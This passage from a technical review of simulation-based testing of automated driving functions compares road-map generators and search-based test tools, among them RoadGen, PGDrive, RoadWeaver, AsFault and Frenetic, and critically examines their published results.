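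Suppose one map has a crossroads joined to two straight roads and a curve, and a second map has a crossroads joined to three straight roads. In the first map, only the two straight roads are repeated, because the second map has no joint between a crossroads and a curve. In the second map, all four components are repeated. The similarity is therefore 6/8, or 0.75. RoadGen deletes a map only if the similarity is 1, so it keeps both.

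This measure can treat different maps as duplicates. A crossroads with two straight roads and one curve has a similarity of 1 to a crossroads with one straight road and two curves. The measure also ignores dimensions, so a map with a curve of 50 m radius counts as a duplicate of the same layout with a radius of 500 m. In the second Aachen experiment, a difference of that size decided whether the car completed a left curve.

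Yang and colleagues ran RoadGen for 24 hours at each of five map sizes, from four to eight components, and compared it with a program that picks components at random.

| Measure | RoadGen | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct maps in 24 hours, depending on size | 400 to 580 | 390 to 558 |
| Share of generated maps that were distinct | 19% to 67% | 15% to 56% |
| Average time until every template had occurred | 1.24 hours | 7.75 hours |

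RoadGen used all templates much sooner but produced only 3.9% more distinct maps. It takes longer to choose each component, so it generates fewer maps in total, and its lead in distinct maps comes mainly from producing fewer duplicates. For a tester with a whole day of computing time, the two programs are nearly equal.

To check that the maps work, Yang and colleagues converted a sample of 1,111 into scenes for a simulator. Between 92% and 96% of the conversions succeeded, depending on map size, and the rest failed because a U-shaped road curved too sharply. Apollo 8.0 could plan routes on all the converted maps and drive in a full simulation. They report no faults in Apollo and did not measure code coverage, so the experiment does not show whether more varied maps exercise more of the planner.

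The list of modes in Apollo 7.0 includes none for curves, forks, lane changes or roundabouts, so the planner would probably drive most of RoadGen's components in lane-following mode. A tester who counts modes would therefore treat a straight road and a U-shaped one as the same test, even though a tester who varies the road would consider them very different.

### Running the code and driving well

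Later work on Apollo shows that a planner can reach the right mode and still fail. Kim and colleagues combined transitions between modes with 32 ways another car can move near the car under test. They could test only 30 of the 80 possible transitions, which include staying in the same mode. They could not test several of the others because the simulator map lacked information on yield signs, parking spaces and dead ends. FEAT2MAP adds lights, stop signs and crosswalks automatically, and a generator could add these missing features in the same way.

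In 20,635 tests, the car behaved dangerously or failed its task 520 times (2.5%). Kim and colleagues traced these cases to 15 causes and corrected four of them. Their tests reached 83.6% of the planner's functions and 63.2% of its decisions, not counting code that the tests could not reach by design.

One of the 15 causes depends directly on the dimensions of the road. Apollo does not change lane if the distance between the centres of the two lanes exceeds half their combined width plus a margin of 0.3 m. For lanes 3.5 m wide, the limit is 3.8 m. On the test map, the lane centres were 3.88 m apart, so Apollo stayed in its lane without informing the driver and never reached its destination.

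Line coverage cannot detect this fault, because the line with the comparison runs whether the distance is 3.5 or 3.88 m. A generated map whose lanes lie exactly side by side would not expose it either, since the distance between lane centres would always equal the lane width and the check would always pass. A road template would expose the fault only if it varied lane spacing separately from lane width.

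Another fault occurs when the planner changes mode at an unexpected moment. Apollo makes the car stop at a stop sign by placing a virtual wall in front of it, and only the stop sign mode can remove the wall. If the car fails to change lane and plans a new route after its front has crossed the stop line, the planner switches to lane following, so the wall stays and the car never moves again. The FEAT2MAP tests covered both modes, but the fault appears only when the car switches between them at the wrong time. Kim and colleagues found it by testing transitions between modes.

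Even so, they never reached the creep stage of the right turn. After the stop, the car always moved faster than a threshold in the program, so the planner skipped to the next stage. FEAT2MAP never entered the right-turn mode, so neither study tested how Apollo creeps round a corner at a red light. Kim and colleagues found the gap by checking which code had not run, which is the most useful application of code coverage. *Fine-grained Testing for Autonomous Driving Software* (2025) used the same method to show that the developers' own tests of Autoware, another open-source driving function, leave whole files unchecked, including one that estimates the vehicle's position.

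Tests of Autoware also suggest that one scenario may not represent its whole category. *Txt2Sce* (2025) compared scenarios of one category in which the car starts from different positions. When the car started in the opposite lane, the path was inconsistent between two parts of the planner, and the program crashed. A tester who had represented the category with a different starting position would have recorded a pass.

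The faults in Apollo may no longer be present in current software. Kim and colleagues published their results in January 2026 but tested version 7.0, which was the latest when FEAT2MAP appeared in 2022. Their method takes the modes and transitions from the code, so this work would have to be repeated for a new version. A road template can be used without knowing the modes and transitions, and it works for any driving function that can read the map.

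## Generated maps and learned drivers: PGDrive to RoadWeaver

Testers can list Apollo's driving modes because programmers wrote them. Many newer driving functions are neural networks that learn to drive from examples or by trial and error, and their code contains no such list. A network can also overfit, meaning that it drives well on the roads it was trained on and badly on others. Testers therefore need roads that they know were not used in training, and a map generator can supply as many as they want.

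### Building a map block by block

*Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2020) presented PGDrive, a simulator that generates its own maps. At the time, CARLA had only about ten towns, all designed by hand. PGDrive assembles its maps from seven types of road block: straight road, curve, ramp, fork (where the main road gains or loses lanes), roundabout, T-junction and crossroads. Each type has its own adjustable parameters, such as length, curvature or number of lanes.

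Every block has one or more sockets, usually short pieces of straight road where another block can attach. A T-junction has three and a roundabout has four. The program adds one block at a time:

1. It picks one of the seven types, all equally likely, and draws random values for its dimensions.
2. It picks a socket on the existing map and one on the new block, and rotates the block until they line up.
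3. It keeps the block if none of its lanes cross the existing map. Otherwise it discards the block and tries another, up to a fixed number of attempts.
4. If every attempt fails, it removes the block it placed before and continues from there.

The last step is called backtracking. Suppose the map has a straight road and a curve that bends back towards it, so that no third block fits. The program deletes the curve and draws a new block, perhaps one that bends the other way. The program stops when the map has the required number of blocks.

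The sockets make the joints easy to drive because a short straight piece usually separates a left curve from a right curve. In the second Aachen experiment, by contrast, Konthala and colleagues suspected that the transitions between road elements were a cause of the crashes.

### Training on one map or a thousand

Li, Peng and colleagues trained networks on these maps by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and receives points for the results. A network gained 20 points for reaching the destination and lost 10 for a crash and 5 for driving off the road. It also gained a few points for progress and speed, and lost some for abrupt steering. Its inputs were the distance to obstacles in 240 directions, its distance from the road edges, points along its route, and the positions of the four nearest vehicles, with no camera images.

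The researchers made seven training sets of 1 to 1,000 maps and trained separate networks on each, using two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. They repeated every experiment five times and tested all the networks on the same unseen maps. PGDrive always builds the same map from the same random seed, so they kept the test maps out of training by using different seeds. All roads had three lanes, each 3.5 m wide.

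The networks trained on one map drove well on it but much worse on the test maps. As the number of training maps grew, the networks reached their destination more often on the test maps, and crashed and left the road less often. With the largest training sets, they drove about as well on the test maps as on the training maps. Li, Peng and colleagues publish these results as curves without percentages, so readers can only estimate the gap between training and test performance.

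Every network was tested on the same maps, and the networks trained on many maps could drive them. The networks trained on one map therefore failed because the test maps were unfamiliar, not because the roads were too hard. A learned driver's weak spots depend on its training set as well as on the shape of the road, so engineers have to look for them again after each retraining.

Traffic also contributes to the gap. PGDrive places other vehicles on each map, with random types, speeds and destinations, so an unseen map brings unfamiliar traffic too. In another experiment, networks trained with varying traffic density drove better than those trained at one density, even in traffic denser than either group had met in training. The researchers would have had to repeat the test on empty maps to isolate the effect of the road.

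In another experiment, they trained one network on 300 maps of a single block and another on 100 maps of three blocks, so each had 300 blocks in total. Both learned their training maps, but the second did better on unseen three-block maps. This may be because it had trained on transitions between blocks, but three-block maps also require longer drives, which the first network had not trained on.

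### Generated roads and real roads

All of PGDrive's test maps come from the same generator as its training maps, so a network could learn patterns specific to the generator, such as its straight sockets, and still fail on real roads. *MetaDrive* (2021), which describes PGDrive's successor, tests this with recorded scenes from Waymo, the robotaxi company. Networks trained on more generated maps did better on other generated maps, as before, but no better on the real scenes. In another test, which kept the training set at 100 scenes, networks drove better on unseen real scenes as the share of real training scenes rose from 0 to 100%.

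In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in small mobile robots. A network trained on sparse layouts reached its goal on 3.3% of maps from a maze generator, while one trained on maps from four generators reached its goal 91.5% of the time on average. Engineers who test a learned driver on generated maps should therefore use a different generator from the one that made its training maps.

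More training maps also help on real roads. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained networks on between 10 and 50,000 Waymo scenes, each with a road map and the starting positions of the vehicles. Copies of the same network drove all the vehicles, a method called self-play. In the tests, the network drove one car and all other road users repeated their recorded movements. The share of runs with a collision fell from 25.2% with 10 training scenes to 2% with 50,000. The table shows results for 200 harder scenes, in which the car's path crosses those of many others.

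| Training scenes | Goal reached without colliding or leaving the road | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 50% |
| 100 | 60% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 89% | 10% |
| 50,000 | 91% | 9% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first 1,000 scenes. Some of the later collisions were unavoidable, because a vehicle replaying a recording can hit the car from behind. Each new scene has new traffic as well as a new road, as in PGDrive.

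### Learned drivers in unfamiliar towns

More recent tests use complete towns and are mostly closed-loop, so the network's own steering and braking determine what it encounters next. Town13 in CARLA covers about 100 km², and its standard test has 20 routes averaging 12.4 km. *LEAD* (2025) reports results there for TFv6, a network that drives with cameras, laser scanners and radar. TFv6 scored 14.65 out of 100 when its training included Town13 and 4.04 when its developers withheld the town. Its average route completion fell from 72% to 40%, while its penalty factor for violations hardly changed. The same network scores up to 95 on Bench2Drive, a popular benchmark with much shorter routes, all in towns that it had seen in training.

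A new town also differs from the training towns in scenery and traffic. In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) trained camera-based networks in two CARLA towns and tested them in two others, with no traffic and constant weather. Their best method completed 85.6% of the drives in Town04 but only 36.6% in Town03. They did not give the network its route, so in a new town it had no information about which way to turn at a junction, and some failures may be wrong turns made for that reason.

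Town04, which has a large highway, was one of the two hardest towns for every method in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), but those networks had trained only in Town02. The two studies differ in other ways, but this contrast also suggests that a layout's difficulty depends on what the network was trained on.

The clearest evidence about road shape comes from networks that do not use cameras. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate human drivers in Boston. It received the road edges, lanes and nearby vehicles directly, so unfamiliar buildings could not affect its driving. It reached its goal in 55.8% of unseen Boston scenes and 42.3% of Singapore scenes.

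People drive on the left in Singapore, so Wang and colleagues also mirrored the Singapore map. Success rose only to 44.0%, which closes about an eighth of the gap, so the driving side explains little of it. In Singapore, the network drove off the road in 36.0% of all runs and was involved in a collision in only 3.9%.

The network then practised by self-play on maps of Singapore, with traffic generated from speed limits and typical densities. It saw no recordings of people driving there. Its success rate rose to about 90%, and it left the road in only 0.9% of runs. More self-play in Boston helped much less. The network could therefore learn most of what it lacked from the Singapore map, which supports testing learned drivers on varied roads. However, the original network performed poorly even in the city where it was trained, and a commercial driving function's performance might drop less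 in a new city.

Benchmarks can hide such weaknesses if they reuse places from the training data. In NAVSIM, which scores planned paths on recorded scenes rather than in closed loop, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) trained each model twice, once on the usual data and once on data from areas separate from the test scenes, and compared the two versions on scenes that neither had trained on. Without training data from the test area, the three models that use sensor input scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100, and a model without sensor input scored 1.5 points lower.

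For the DiffusionDrive model, the difference was 6.9 points at places that a training drive had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere. Models trained on the usual data even drew road layouts that no camera could see, so they had memorised the places. A newly generated map rules out this kind of memory because the place did not exist during training.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses pairs of CARLA routes that have the same road and traffic and differ in only one thing, such as the type of obstacle. These changes reduced the success rate of seven learned drivers by 22.8% on average. The same design could be used to test road layouts, with a road template providing pairs that differ only in curve radius or lane width.

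### How RoadWeaver learns to draw maps

The block-based generators, including RoadGen, can only combine shapes that a person has defined. A learned generator is instead trained on real maps and produces new ones that resemble them. HDMapGen (2021) generates lane maps as graphs, and ControlMap (2026) adds ways to control the result, but both mainly produce small map sections. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed *RoadWeaver* to generate whole networks. They trained it on about 58,000 pieces of OpenStreetMap, each covering about 2 by 2 km, from 144 cities. The generator works in three stages.

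The first stage draws a skeleton of the main roads. For training, a program turns each real road network into a grid of cells that records the direction of the roads and where roads, junctions and road ends are. One neural network compresses this grid into a smaller grid of symbols from a fixed set. A second learns to fill in hidden symbols from the visible ones, so it can take the whole layout into account. To make a new map, it fills in an entire grid of symbols, and the program turns the result back into roads. The user can set the road density and how grid-like, radial or irregular the road network is.

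The second stage grows local roads from the skeleton. At each point p, the program calculates the prevailing road direction from nearby points on the skeleton:

T(p) = Σ gᵢ tᵢtᵢᵀ / Σ gᵢ

Here tᵢ is the direction of the skeleton at point i, and the weight gᵢ shrinks with the distance from p. The matrix tᵢtᵢᵀ is the same for a road pointing north and one pointing south, so opposite directions do not cancel out. The matrix T has two characteristic directions, the main direction of the nearby roads and the one at right angles to it. A new road starts beside the skeleton and advances in small steps. At each step it turns towards whichever of these is closer to its heading, with some random variation.

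The road stops at the edge of the map, at a maximum length, or when it comes close enough to another road to join it. The program then connects loose ends to nearby roads, deletes isolated pieces and fills large empty areas.

This rule probably makes very sharp junctions rare, because new roads tend to run parallel or at right angles to existing ones. A tester who wants junctions of 45°, the sharpest in the first Aachen experiment, would do better with a template.

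In the third stage, the program assigns lanes to each road, builds connecting lanes through the junctions and repairs places where lanes conflict. It can export the finished map in OpenDRIVE format.

### What RoadWeaver's results measure

Li, Chen and colleagues compared RoadWeaver with three earlier generators on maps with about 35 to 40 nodes (junctions, road ends and turning points).

| Generator | Pairs of nodes with a route between them | Nodes that are dead ends | Average gap between lane ends that should meet |
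|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | 99.3% | 43.0% | 8.17 m |
| RoadGen | 100.0% | 12.8% | 4.80 m |
| HDMapGen | 56.2% | 42.9% | 4.32 m |
| RoadWeaver | 99.8% | 10.7% | 0.24 m |

RoadWeaver took 1.39 to 3.50 seconds per map, so a tester could generate 1,000 maps in under an hour. RoadGen took about 50 to 370 seconds, depending on map size.

These figures measure whether a map is valid, meaning that its roads are connected and its lanes meet, but not how realistic it is or how well it exposes faults. Having fewer dead ends is convenient for long test drives, but real towns have plenty of dead ends.

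The large gaps for MetaDrive and RoadGen are hard to believe. Networks learn to drive across MetaDrive's joints, and Apollo could drive on RoadGen's maps, which would be difficult if lanes ended 5 or 8 m from where they should continue. The gaps may come from how Li, Chen and colleagues converted or measured these maps.

Even RoadWeaver's 0.24 m gap could affect a test. A 1.8 m wide car has 0.85 m of room on each side in a 3.5 m lane, so a sideways step of 0.24 m would use up more than a quarter of that room and add sideways jerk. The published figure combines sideways gaps with gaps along the lane, which matter less.

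In the published tests, no driving function drove on the maps. Li, Chen and colleagues loaded 100 maps into Tactics2D, a lightweight simulator, and all of them opened without manual changes. They then requested ten routes on each map, and the simulator's route planner found 98.7% of the 1,000 routes. Finding a route only requires connected lanes, so a car may still be unable to follow it if a turn is too tight. The planner failed on 13 routes, whereas a reachability of 99.8% would suggest about two failures. Some lanes may lack connections that the road network has, or the planner may have limits of its own.

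Engineers could check whether RoadWeaver's maps are useful for testing by running a learned driver on them and on maps from a block-based generator, then comparing the failures. However, RoadWeaver's settings describe only the network as a whole, so a user can ask for a dense, irregular town but not for a tight left curve with narrow lanes, where the Aachen prototype failed.

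## Roads built to cause failure: AsFault, its successors and sensor-based design

Testers who already suspect that tight left curves cause failures can write a template for them. Otherwise they have to spread the runs over every kind of road, and most runs will be uneventful. Search-based testing needs fewer runs because it uses earlier results to choose the next test. ATLAS varies the traffic at a junction in this way. Other programs vary the road itself. They start from random roads, keep the ones on which the car came closest to leaving its lane, and alter them until it does leave.

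### How AsFault breeds roads

*Automatically Testing Self-Driving Cars with Search-based Procedural Content Generation* (Gambi, Müller and Fraser, 2019) presented AsFault, an early program of this kind. The method comes from Müller's 2018 master's thesis, *Evolutionary Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, which describes every step. Like ATLAS, AsFault uses a genetic algorithm, which works in rounds called generations.

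The roads are flat and have one lane of fixed width in each direction. Each road is a chain of pieces, which are either straights of up to 300 m or turns of up to 120° around a pivot at most 50 m away. Every piece starts at the position and heading where the previous one ended, so the program can cut a road between any two pieces and attach a different rear part.

In Müller's experiments, the algorithm works as follows:

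1. It builds 25 random roads, each in a square of 2 by 2 km. A road starts at a random point on the edge and grows piece by piece until it leaves the square. The program backtracks if a new piece makes the road cross itself or lead away from the opposite side.
2. A car drives along every road in BeamNG, a simulator that grew out of a driving game and models vehicles as points joined by springs. The program records the car's position four times a second.
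3. Each road gets a fitness value, which is the largest distance between the car and the centre of its lane during the drive.
4. The program picks pairs of roads at random, with a preference for high fitness, cuts each road at a random joint and swaps the rear parts. This step is called crossover.
5. In some roads, it replaces a random piece with a new one. This step is called mutation.
6. It discards any new road that crosses itself or no longer reaches the edge of the square, and tries the operation again. The chance that it gives up rises with each failure.
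7. It copies the best road unchanged into the next generation and returns to step 2. After 50 generations it stops.

Later programs often use the distance to the lane edge as fitness. This distance is w/2 − d, where w is the lane width and d is the car's distance from the centre of the lane. All lanes here have the same width, so both distances rank the roads in the same order. Either is more useful to the search than a count of failures, because the first generations may contain none. With either measure, a road on which the car drifts 1.2 m from the centre is a better parent than one on which it drifts 0.3 m, although the car passes the test on both.

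A test fails when the car has an out-of-bounds episode. Müller counts an unbroken series of positions outside the lane as one episode, however long it lasts. He represents the car by the centre of its rear axle, so about half of the car is already over the line when an episode begins.

### More failures on fewer kinds of road

Müller tested BeamNG's built-in driver, which knows the exact shape of the road, in a careful and a reckless setting. For comparison, he generated 50 random sets of 25 roads and kept the set with the most episodes, so both methods simulated 1,250 drives. He repeated each experiment at least five times.

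| Set of 25 tests | Out-of-bounds episodes | Share of possible pairs of road pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Random, careful driver | 28.4 | 0.30% |
| Evolved, careful driver | 47.0 | 0.13% |
| Random, reckless driver | 25.0 | 0.30% |
| Evolved, reckless driver | 44.3 | 0.14% |
| Evolved, several roads per test, careful driver | 98.2 | 0.13% |

With the careful driver, the evolved roads caused about 65% more episodes than the best random set, and with the reckless driver, 77% more. However, the comparison covers only the final 25 roads. The other 49 random sets must have caused episodes too, and a tester who wanted as many different failures as possible would have kept them.

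The last column measures diversity. Müller grouped turns by angle and pivot distance, and straights by length, then counted the distinct pairs of groups that occurred next to each other. His definition gives about 95,000 possible pairs, so the random set covers about 285 of them and the evolved set about 120. The evolved set caused more episodes while covering fewer than half as many pairs, and Müller suspects that many of these episodes repeat the same flaw.

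In the last row, each test is a network of crossing roads, and the car drives a path through it. The number of episodes doubled and diversity stayed the same. Müller had seen the driver turn into the wrong lane at crossings, which is a new kind of failure. But the program also picks the longest of several possible paths, and a longer drive offers more chances to fail, so this experiment has the same weakness as the one in Xi'an.

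The reckless driver left the lane slightly fewer times than the careful one, but it stayed out for longer each time. Because a long episode counts the same as a short one, a tester who ranked the two settings by number of episodes alone would have preferred the reckless one, even though it was worse.

Most episodes began on sharp, narrow turns. Some began on straights because the car had barely made the previous turn, so a car does not always leave its lane at the place that caused the failure. Crossover can also cut a road between the cause and its effect, for instance between a long straight and the bend that the car enters too fast. *Preliminary Evaluation of Path-aware Crossover Operators for Search-Based Test Data Generation* proposes new operators that keep such pieces together, and reports more vision errors than with the original operators.

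Each experiment took about 34 hours, of which the simulator used 33. Saving runs is worthwhile only because simulation is so slow.

### One simulator and one time budget

Several groups soon built their own generators, each with its own simulator settings and definition of failure. From 2021, a workshop on search-based software testing held an annual competition in which the tools ran under the same conditions. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) describes the third round.

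A tool submits a road as a list of points. The organisers' software joins the points with a smooth curve and rejects the road if it crosses itself, turns too sharply or leaves a square of 200 by 200 m. It then runs the drive in BeamNG and returns the result, which the tool can use to choose its next road. All roads are flat, with two lanes and grass on both sides, and the weather is always sunny.

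The tolerance is the share of the car that may be outside the lane before the run counts as a failure. At 85%, a run fails only when the car is almost completely outside.

| Round and driver | Time for each run of a tool | Speed limit | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, first setting | 5 hours | None | 95% |
| 2021, second setting | 2 hours | 70 km/h | 85% |
| 2023, BeamNG.AI | 3 hours | 70 km/h | 85% |
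| 2023, DAVE-2 | 3 hours | 25 km/h | 10% |

DAVE-2 is a neural network that calculates a steering angle from a camera image. Biagiola and colleagues trained it on drives in which BeamNG.AI, the simulator's own driver, kept to the middle of the lane.

The 2023 results against BeamNG.AI are averages over six runs, and those against DAVE-2 over five.

| Tool | Roads tried (BeamNG.AI) | Valid roads | Failures (BeamNG.AI) | Failures (DAVE-2) |
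|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 278 | 96% | 43.3 | 6.0 |
| RIGAA | 323 | 95% | 30.3 | 4.2 |
| WOGAN | 736 | 54% | 22.8 | 0.4 |
| EvoMBT | 295 | 100% | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| RoadSign | 224 | 98% | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Spirale | 429 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 |

WOGAN, which uses a generative neural network, generated more than twice as many roads as CRAG but found about half as many failures. Almost half of WOGAN's roads were invalid, and only about 6% of the valid ones made BeamNG.AI fail, compared with 16% for CRAG.

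CRAG, the winner, sets the lengths and curvatures of a road through a combinatorial model, an idea related to pairwise testing, instead of evolving them. Systematic combination can therefore compete with evolution even when the only aim is to cause failures. The organisers did not enter a random generator, so the results do not show how much any tool gained over chance. In *A search-based framework for automatic generation of testing environments for cyber–physical systems*, Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol compared their own generator, AmbieGen, with random search and found that AmbieGen performed better.

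The organisers wanted to reward the variety of failures as well as their number. They described the road around each failure by four features: the number of directions it covers, its tightest curve, how much the steering varied and how close the car drove to the edge of the lane. Dividing each feature into ten intervals gives a map of 10,000 cells, and each tool's score is the share of the occupied cells that it reached. The final ranking matched the ranking by number of failures against BeamNG.AI. Biagiola and colleagues interpret this match as a sign that the failures were diverse. It could also mean that the cells are too small, because two nearly identical roads count as different if one feature falls on opposite sides of a boundary between intervals.

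### Deeper moves the control points

Deeper performed poorly in the 2021 round. In *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study*, Moghadam, Borg and colleagues (2022) then replaced its search algorithm and compared the new versions with the published results of that round.

Deeper stores a road as a short list of control points on the map and draws a smooth curve through them. Mutation changes one coordinate of one point, and crossover swaps the rear parts of two lists. The points keep their places on the map, so the two halves may not fit together, and the program tries up to five cutting points. Moghadam and colleagues found that crossover mostly produced either near-copies of the parents or invalid roads, so they relied more on mutation, with a rate of 70%.

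One version keeps 70 roads, makes 30 new ones and selects the next 70 from all 100. Another makes 100 new roads and selects only from these, discarding all the parent roads. With five hours and no speed limit, the version that keeps parents found at least twice as many failures as the best entrant of 2021, while the version that discards them did much worse. With two hours and a speed limit, neither was significantly better than Frenetic, another entrant.

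Part of the advantage came from the starting roads. They came from an improved random generator, and a tenth of them were failures from an earlier five-hour run of Deeper that did not count towards the budget. Moghadam and colleagues also report that ordinary random starting roads rarely led to failures at high tolerances.

Keeping parents also favours repetition, because a road that makes the car fail stays in the set and its offspring often differ from it by one coordinate of one point. If the car fails on them too, each counts as a new failure.

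The 2021 diversity measure could not detect this. For each failure, it measured the distance to the most different other failure, then averaged these distances. If a tool finds 99 almost identical failures and one unusual one, the average is as high as if all 100 were different, because each of the 99 is far from the unusual one. By this measure, Frenetic still produced more diverse failures than every version of Deeper. Moghadam and colleagues conclude that search algorithms that store roads in the same way reach similar diversity, and that high diversity requires an additional rule to promote it.

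### Frenetic stores the curvature

Frenetic stores a road as a series of curvature values, much as the Aachen generator does, and evolves these series with a genetic algorithm. A tight bend keeps its shape wherever crossover puts it, because curvature does not depend on position or heading. The roads also look natural, because moderate curvature values give smooth curves.

The drawback is that every change moves all of the road after it. If a mutation turns the road by an extra 10°, a point 150 m further on shifts by 26 m, which can push the road off a 200 m map or across itself. Only about half of Frenetic's roads are valid, according to *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* (Blattner, Kehrer and colleagues, 2024).

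Their own tool, Frenilla, keeps the curvature values but changes the fitness function. They object to using distance from the lane centre as the fitness because a good driver moves to the outside before a bend to take it on a wider line. Such a drive gets a high fitness although nothing is wrong with it.

Blattner and colleagues trained a neural network on 12,561 pieces of road, each 50 m long, from earlier simulations. For every point on a new road, the network estimates the probability that the car will be out of bounds there, and the road's fitness is the sum of these probabilities. The program selects the 3,000 roads with the highest fitness, then keeps the 2,000 of these that differ most from the others. It can repeat this for 50 generations without running a simulation. The network correctly classifies 52% of the points where the car left its lane and 96% of those where it did not.

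They simulated 1,174 of these roads. None was invalid, and about 64% made BeamNG.AI fail. They calculate that Frenilla finds about 509 failures in two hours, compared with 20 to 25 for Frenetic in 2021.

This comparison is unfair to Frenetic in three ways:

- Frenilla had learned from thousands of earlier results, while Frenetic started without any.
- For Frenilla, Blattner and colleagues counted only the time logged for the drives, about nine seconds each. In the 2023 competition, where the budget also had to cover generating roads, CRAG needed about 39 seconds per road.
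- They set the tolerance at 30%, whereas the competition used 85%.

Many of Frenilla's roads also resemble the roads it learned from. Frenilla treats two roads as duplicates if the distance between them is below 0.2, and its generated roads lie on average only 0.15 from their nearest neighbour in the training data. By this test, about three quarters of the 1,174 generated roads are near-copies of training roads. Blattner and colleagues present the other 300 or so as proof that the tool can create new roads.

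### Predicting a failure without simulating it

If a network can estimate where a car will fail, testers can also use it to pick out existing roads that are likely to cause a failure and simulate only those. This is called test selection. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2022) presents SDC-Scissor, in which a learned model predicts from the shape of a road, such as its turns and their angles, whether the car will leave its lane. The best model was right for 70% of the roads. It recognised 80% of the roads that caused a failure, and 65% of the roads it selected caused one.

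These three figures are consistent with a set in which about 48 of every 100 roads make the car fail. Out of 100 roads, the model would pick about 59, of which 38 cause a failure. It would skip the other 41, including ten on which the car would have failed. This is useful to a developer looking for faults to fix, but inadequate for a safety case, where the ten missed failures are what matter.

In an earlier version of the work, Khatiri, Birchler and colleagues (2021) reported an accuracy of up to 93.4% on roads from AsFault. The later version mainly used roads from Frenetic. The accuracy of such a model may therefore depend heavily on which generator made the roads.

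Birchler and colleagues found a limit to how well road shape alone can predict failures. They also found that a model trained on one driver was worse at predicting the failures of another. A tester who changes the driving function may therefore have to rerun many simulations to retrain the model.

Güllü, Shah and Pfahl (2025), in *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars*, explain why totals and averages are not enough. A sharp curve at the start of a road is easy because the car is still slow, while a gentler one after a long straight may make it fail. Their model therefore takes the road as a sequence of angles and lengths. It is an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. It processes each road in both directions, since a driver also reacts to what lies ahead.

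The LSTM model was built for the 2025 competition at a software testing conference, for the task of choosing among finished roads. The competition set a speed limit of 120 km/h and a tolerance of 50%. On the main set of 10,000 roads, the model was right for 87%, while the six models in SDC-Scissor averaged 61%. On a second set of 3,559 valid roads, it was right for only 63%.

The car passed on 61% of the roads in the main set and 63% in the second. A program that always predicted a pass would therefore have been right as often as SDC-Scissor on the main set and the LSTM on the second. Based on the published figures, the LSTM recognised about 80% of the failing roads in the main set but only about 40% in the second.

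Güllü and colleagues suggest that the second set is too small to train a neural network. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the model also reached only 63% on the second set after training on all 10,000 roads of the first. Both sets came from Frenetic and used the same simulator settings. One possible cause is near-duplicate roads. If an evolved road is in the training data and its offspring is in the test data, or the reverse, the model can score well because the two are so similar. Testers could check this by keeping related roads on the same side of the split.

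They also found that changing the competition's tolerance for how much of the car may leave the road, anywhere between 20% and 100%, did not change which roads counted as failures. The car usually slid off completely once a fifth of it was on the grass, and usually recovered if less was.

### Deriving the road from the sensors

AsFault and its successors need hundreds of simulated drives and, in most cases, a driver that already knows the road. Ponn, Lanz and Diermeyer (2020), in *Automatic Generation of Road Geometries to Create Challenging Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, design roads to test perception without any drives. They find the direction from which another vehicle could approach and be hardest for the car's sensors to detect, then work out a road that produces this approach. The method requires only a model of the sensors, so a certification body that has no simulation model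 of the vehicle could use it.

As a simplified case, suppose a car has a long-range sensor that reaches 250 m but covers only 5° to either side, and wide-angle sensors that reach 80 m. On a curve of radius R, a vehicle s metres further along the same lane appears at an angle of s/(2R) radians from straight ahead. It leaves the long-range sensor's field of view when this angle exceeds 5° (0.087 radians).

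| Curve radius | Distance at which the vehicle ahead comes into view |
|---|---|
| 1,430 m or more | 250 m, the full range |
| 1,000 m | 175 m |
| 720 m | 126 m |
| 460 m or less | 80 m, through the wide-angle sensors |

German guidelines for the type of motorway that Ponn and colleagues studied require a curve radius of at least 720 m. A car at 130 km/h that brakes at 3.5 m/s² needs 186 m to stop. It has only 126 m available in a curve of that radius, so it has to brake harder if the traffic ahead is standing still. If the vehicle ahead is a lorry doing 80 km/h, the car closes only 28 m while slowing to the same speed, so 126 m is plenty.

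To hide the lorry for as long as possible, the curve has to tighten as the gap shrinks. The lorry stays at the edge of the view if the radius is always 5.7 times the gap. The radius is then about 1,150 m at a gap of 200 m and 720 m at a gap of 126 m, which is the tightest curve the guidelines allow. The gap shrinks by 13.9 m every second, so the car drives on the tightening curve for about five seconds, or 190 m, before the lorry comes into view.

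Ponn and colleagues solve the general problem on a three-dimensional grid in front of the car. Each grid point has a probability P that the sensors detect a vehicle there. They remove the points that no road within the guidelines could reach, then search for the cheapest path from a distant starting point to the car. A step of length d costs

d × (k + P) / (k + 1)

where k sets how much the length of the path matters. With k = 0.1, a metre in full view costs 1 and an unseen metre costs 0.09, so the path may take a long detour to stay hidden. With k = 0.5, an unseen metre costs 0.33. In their example, the direct distance is about 301 m. The cheapest path is 344 m long for k = 0.1 and 308 m for k = 0.5.

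This path describes how the other vehicle moves relative to the car. In the last step, the program converts the path into a drive for each vehicle, with the car at 130 km/h and the other vehicle at 80 km/h, and lays a road around them. It calculates the movement in steps of 0.01 seconds and limits how fast either vehicle may turn. The resulting scenario lasts 14 seconds, in which the car covers 508 m and the other vehicle 312 m.

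The method has not yet found a fault. Ponn and colleagues did not run the scenario in a simulator, and near the 400 m mark the other vehicle would briefly have been outside the road. The detection probability was almost 100% along much of the path, because several sensors overlap and the weather was good, so even the worst possible approach may be easy to detect. Rain, fog or a car with fewer sensors would create more weak spots for the method to find.

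### Failures without a failure rate

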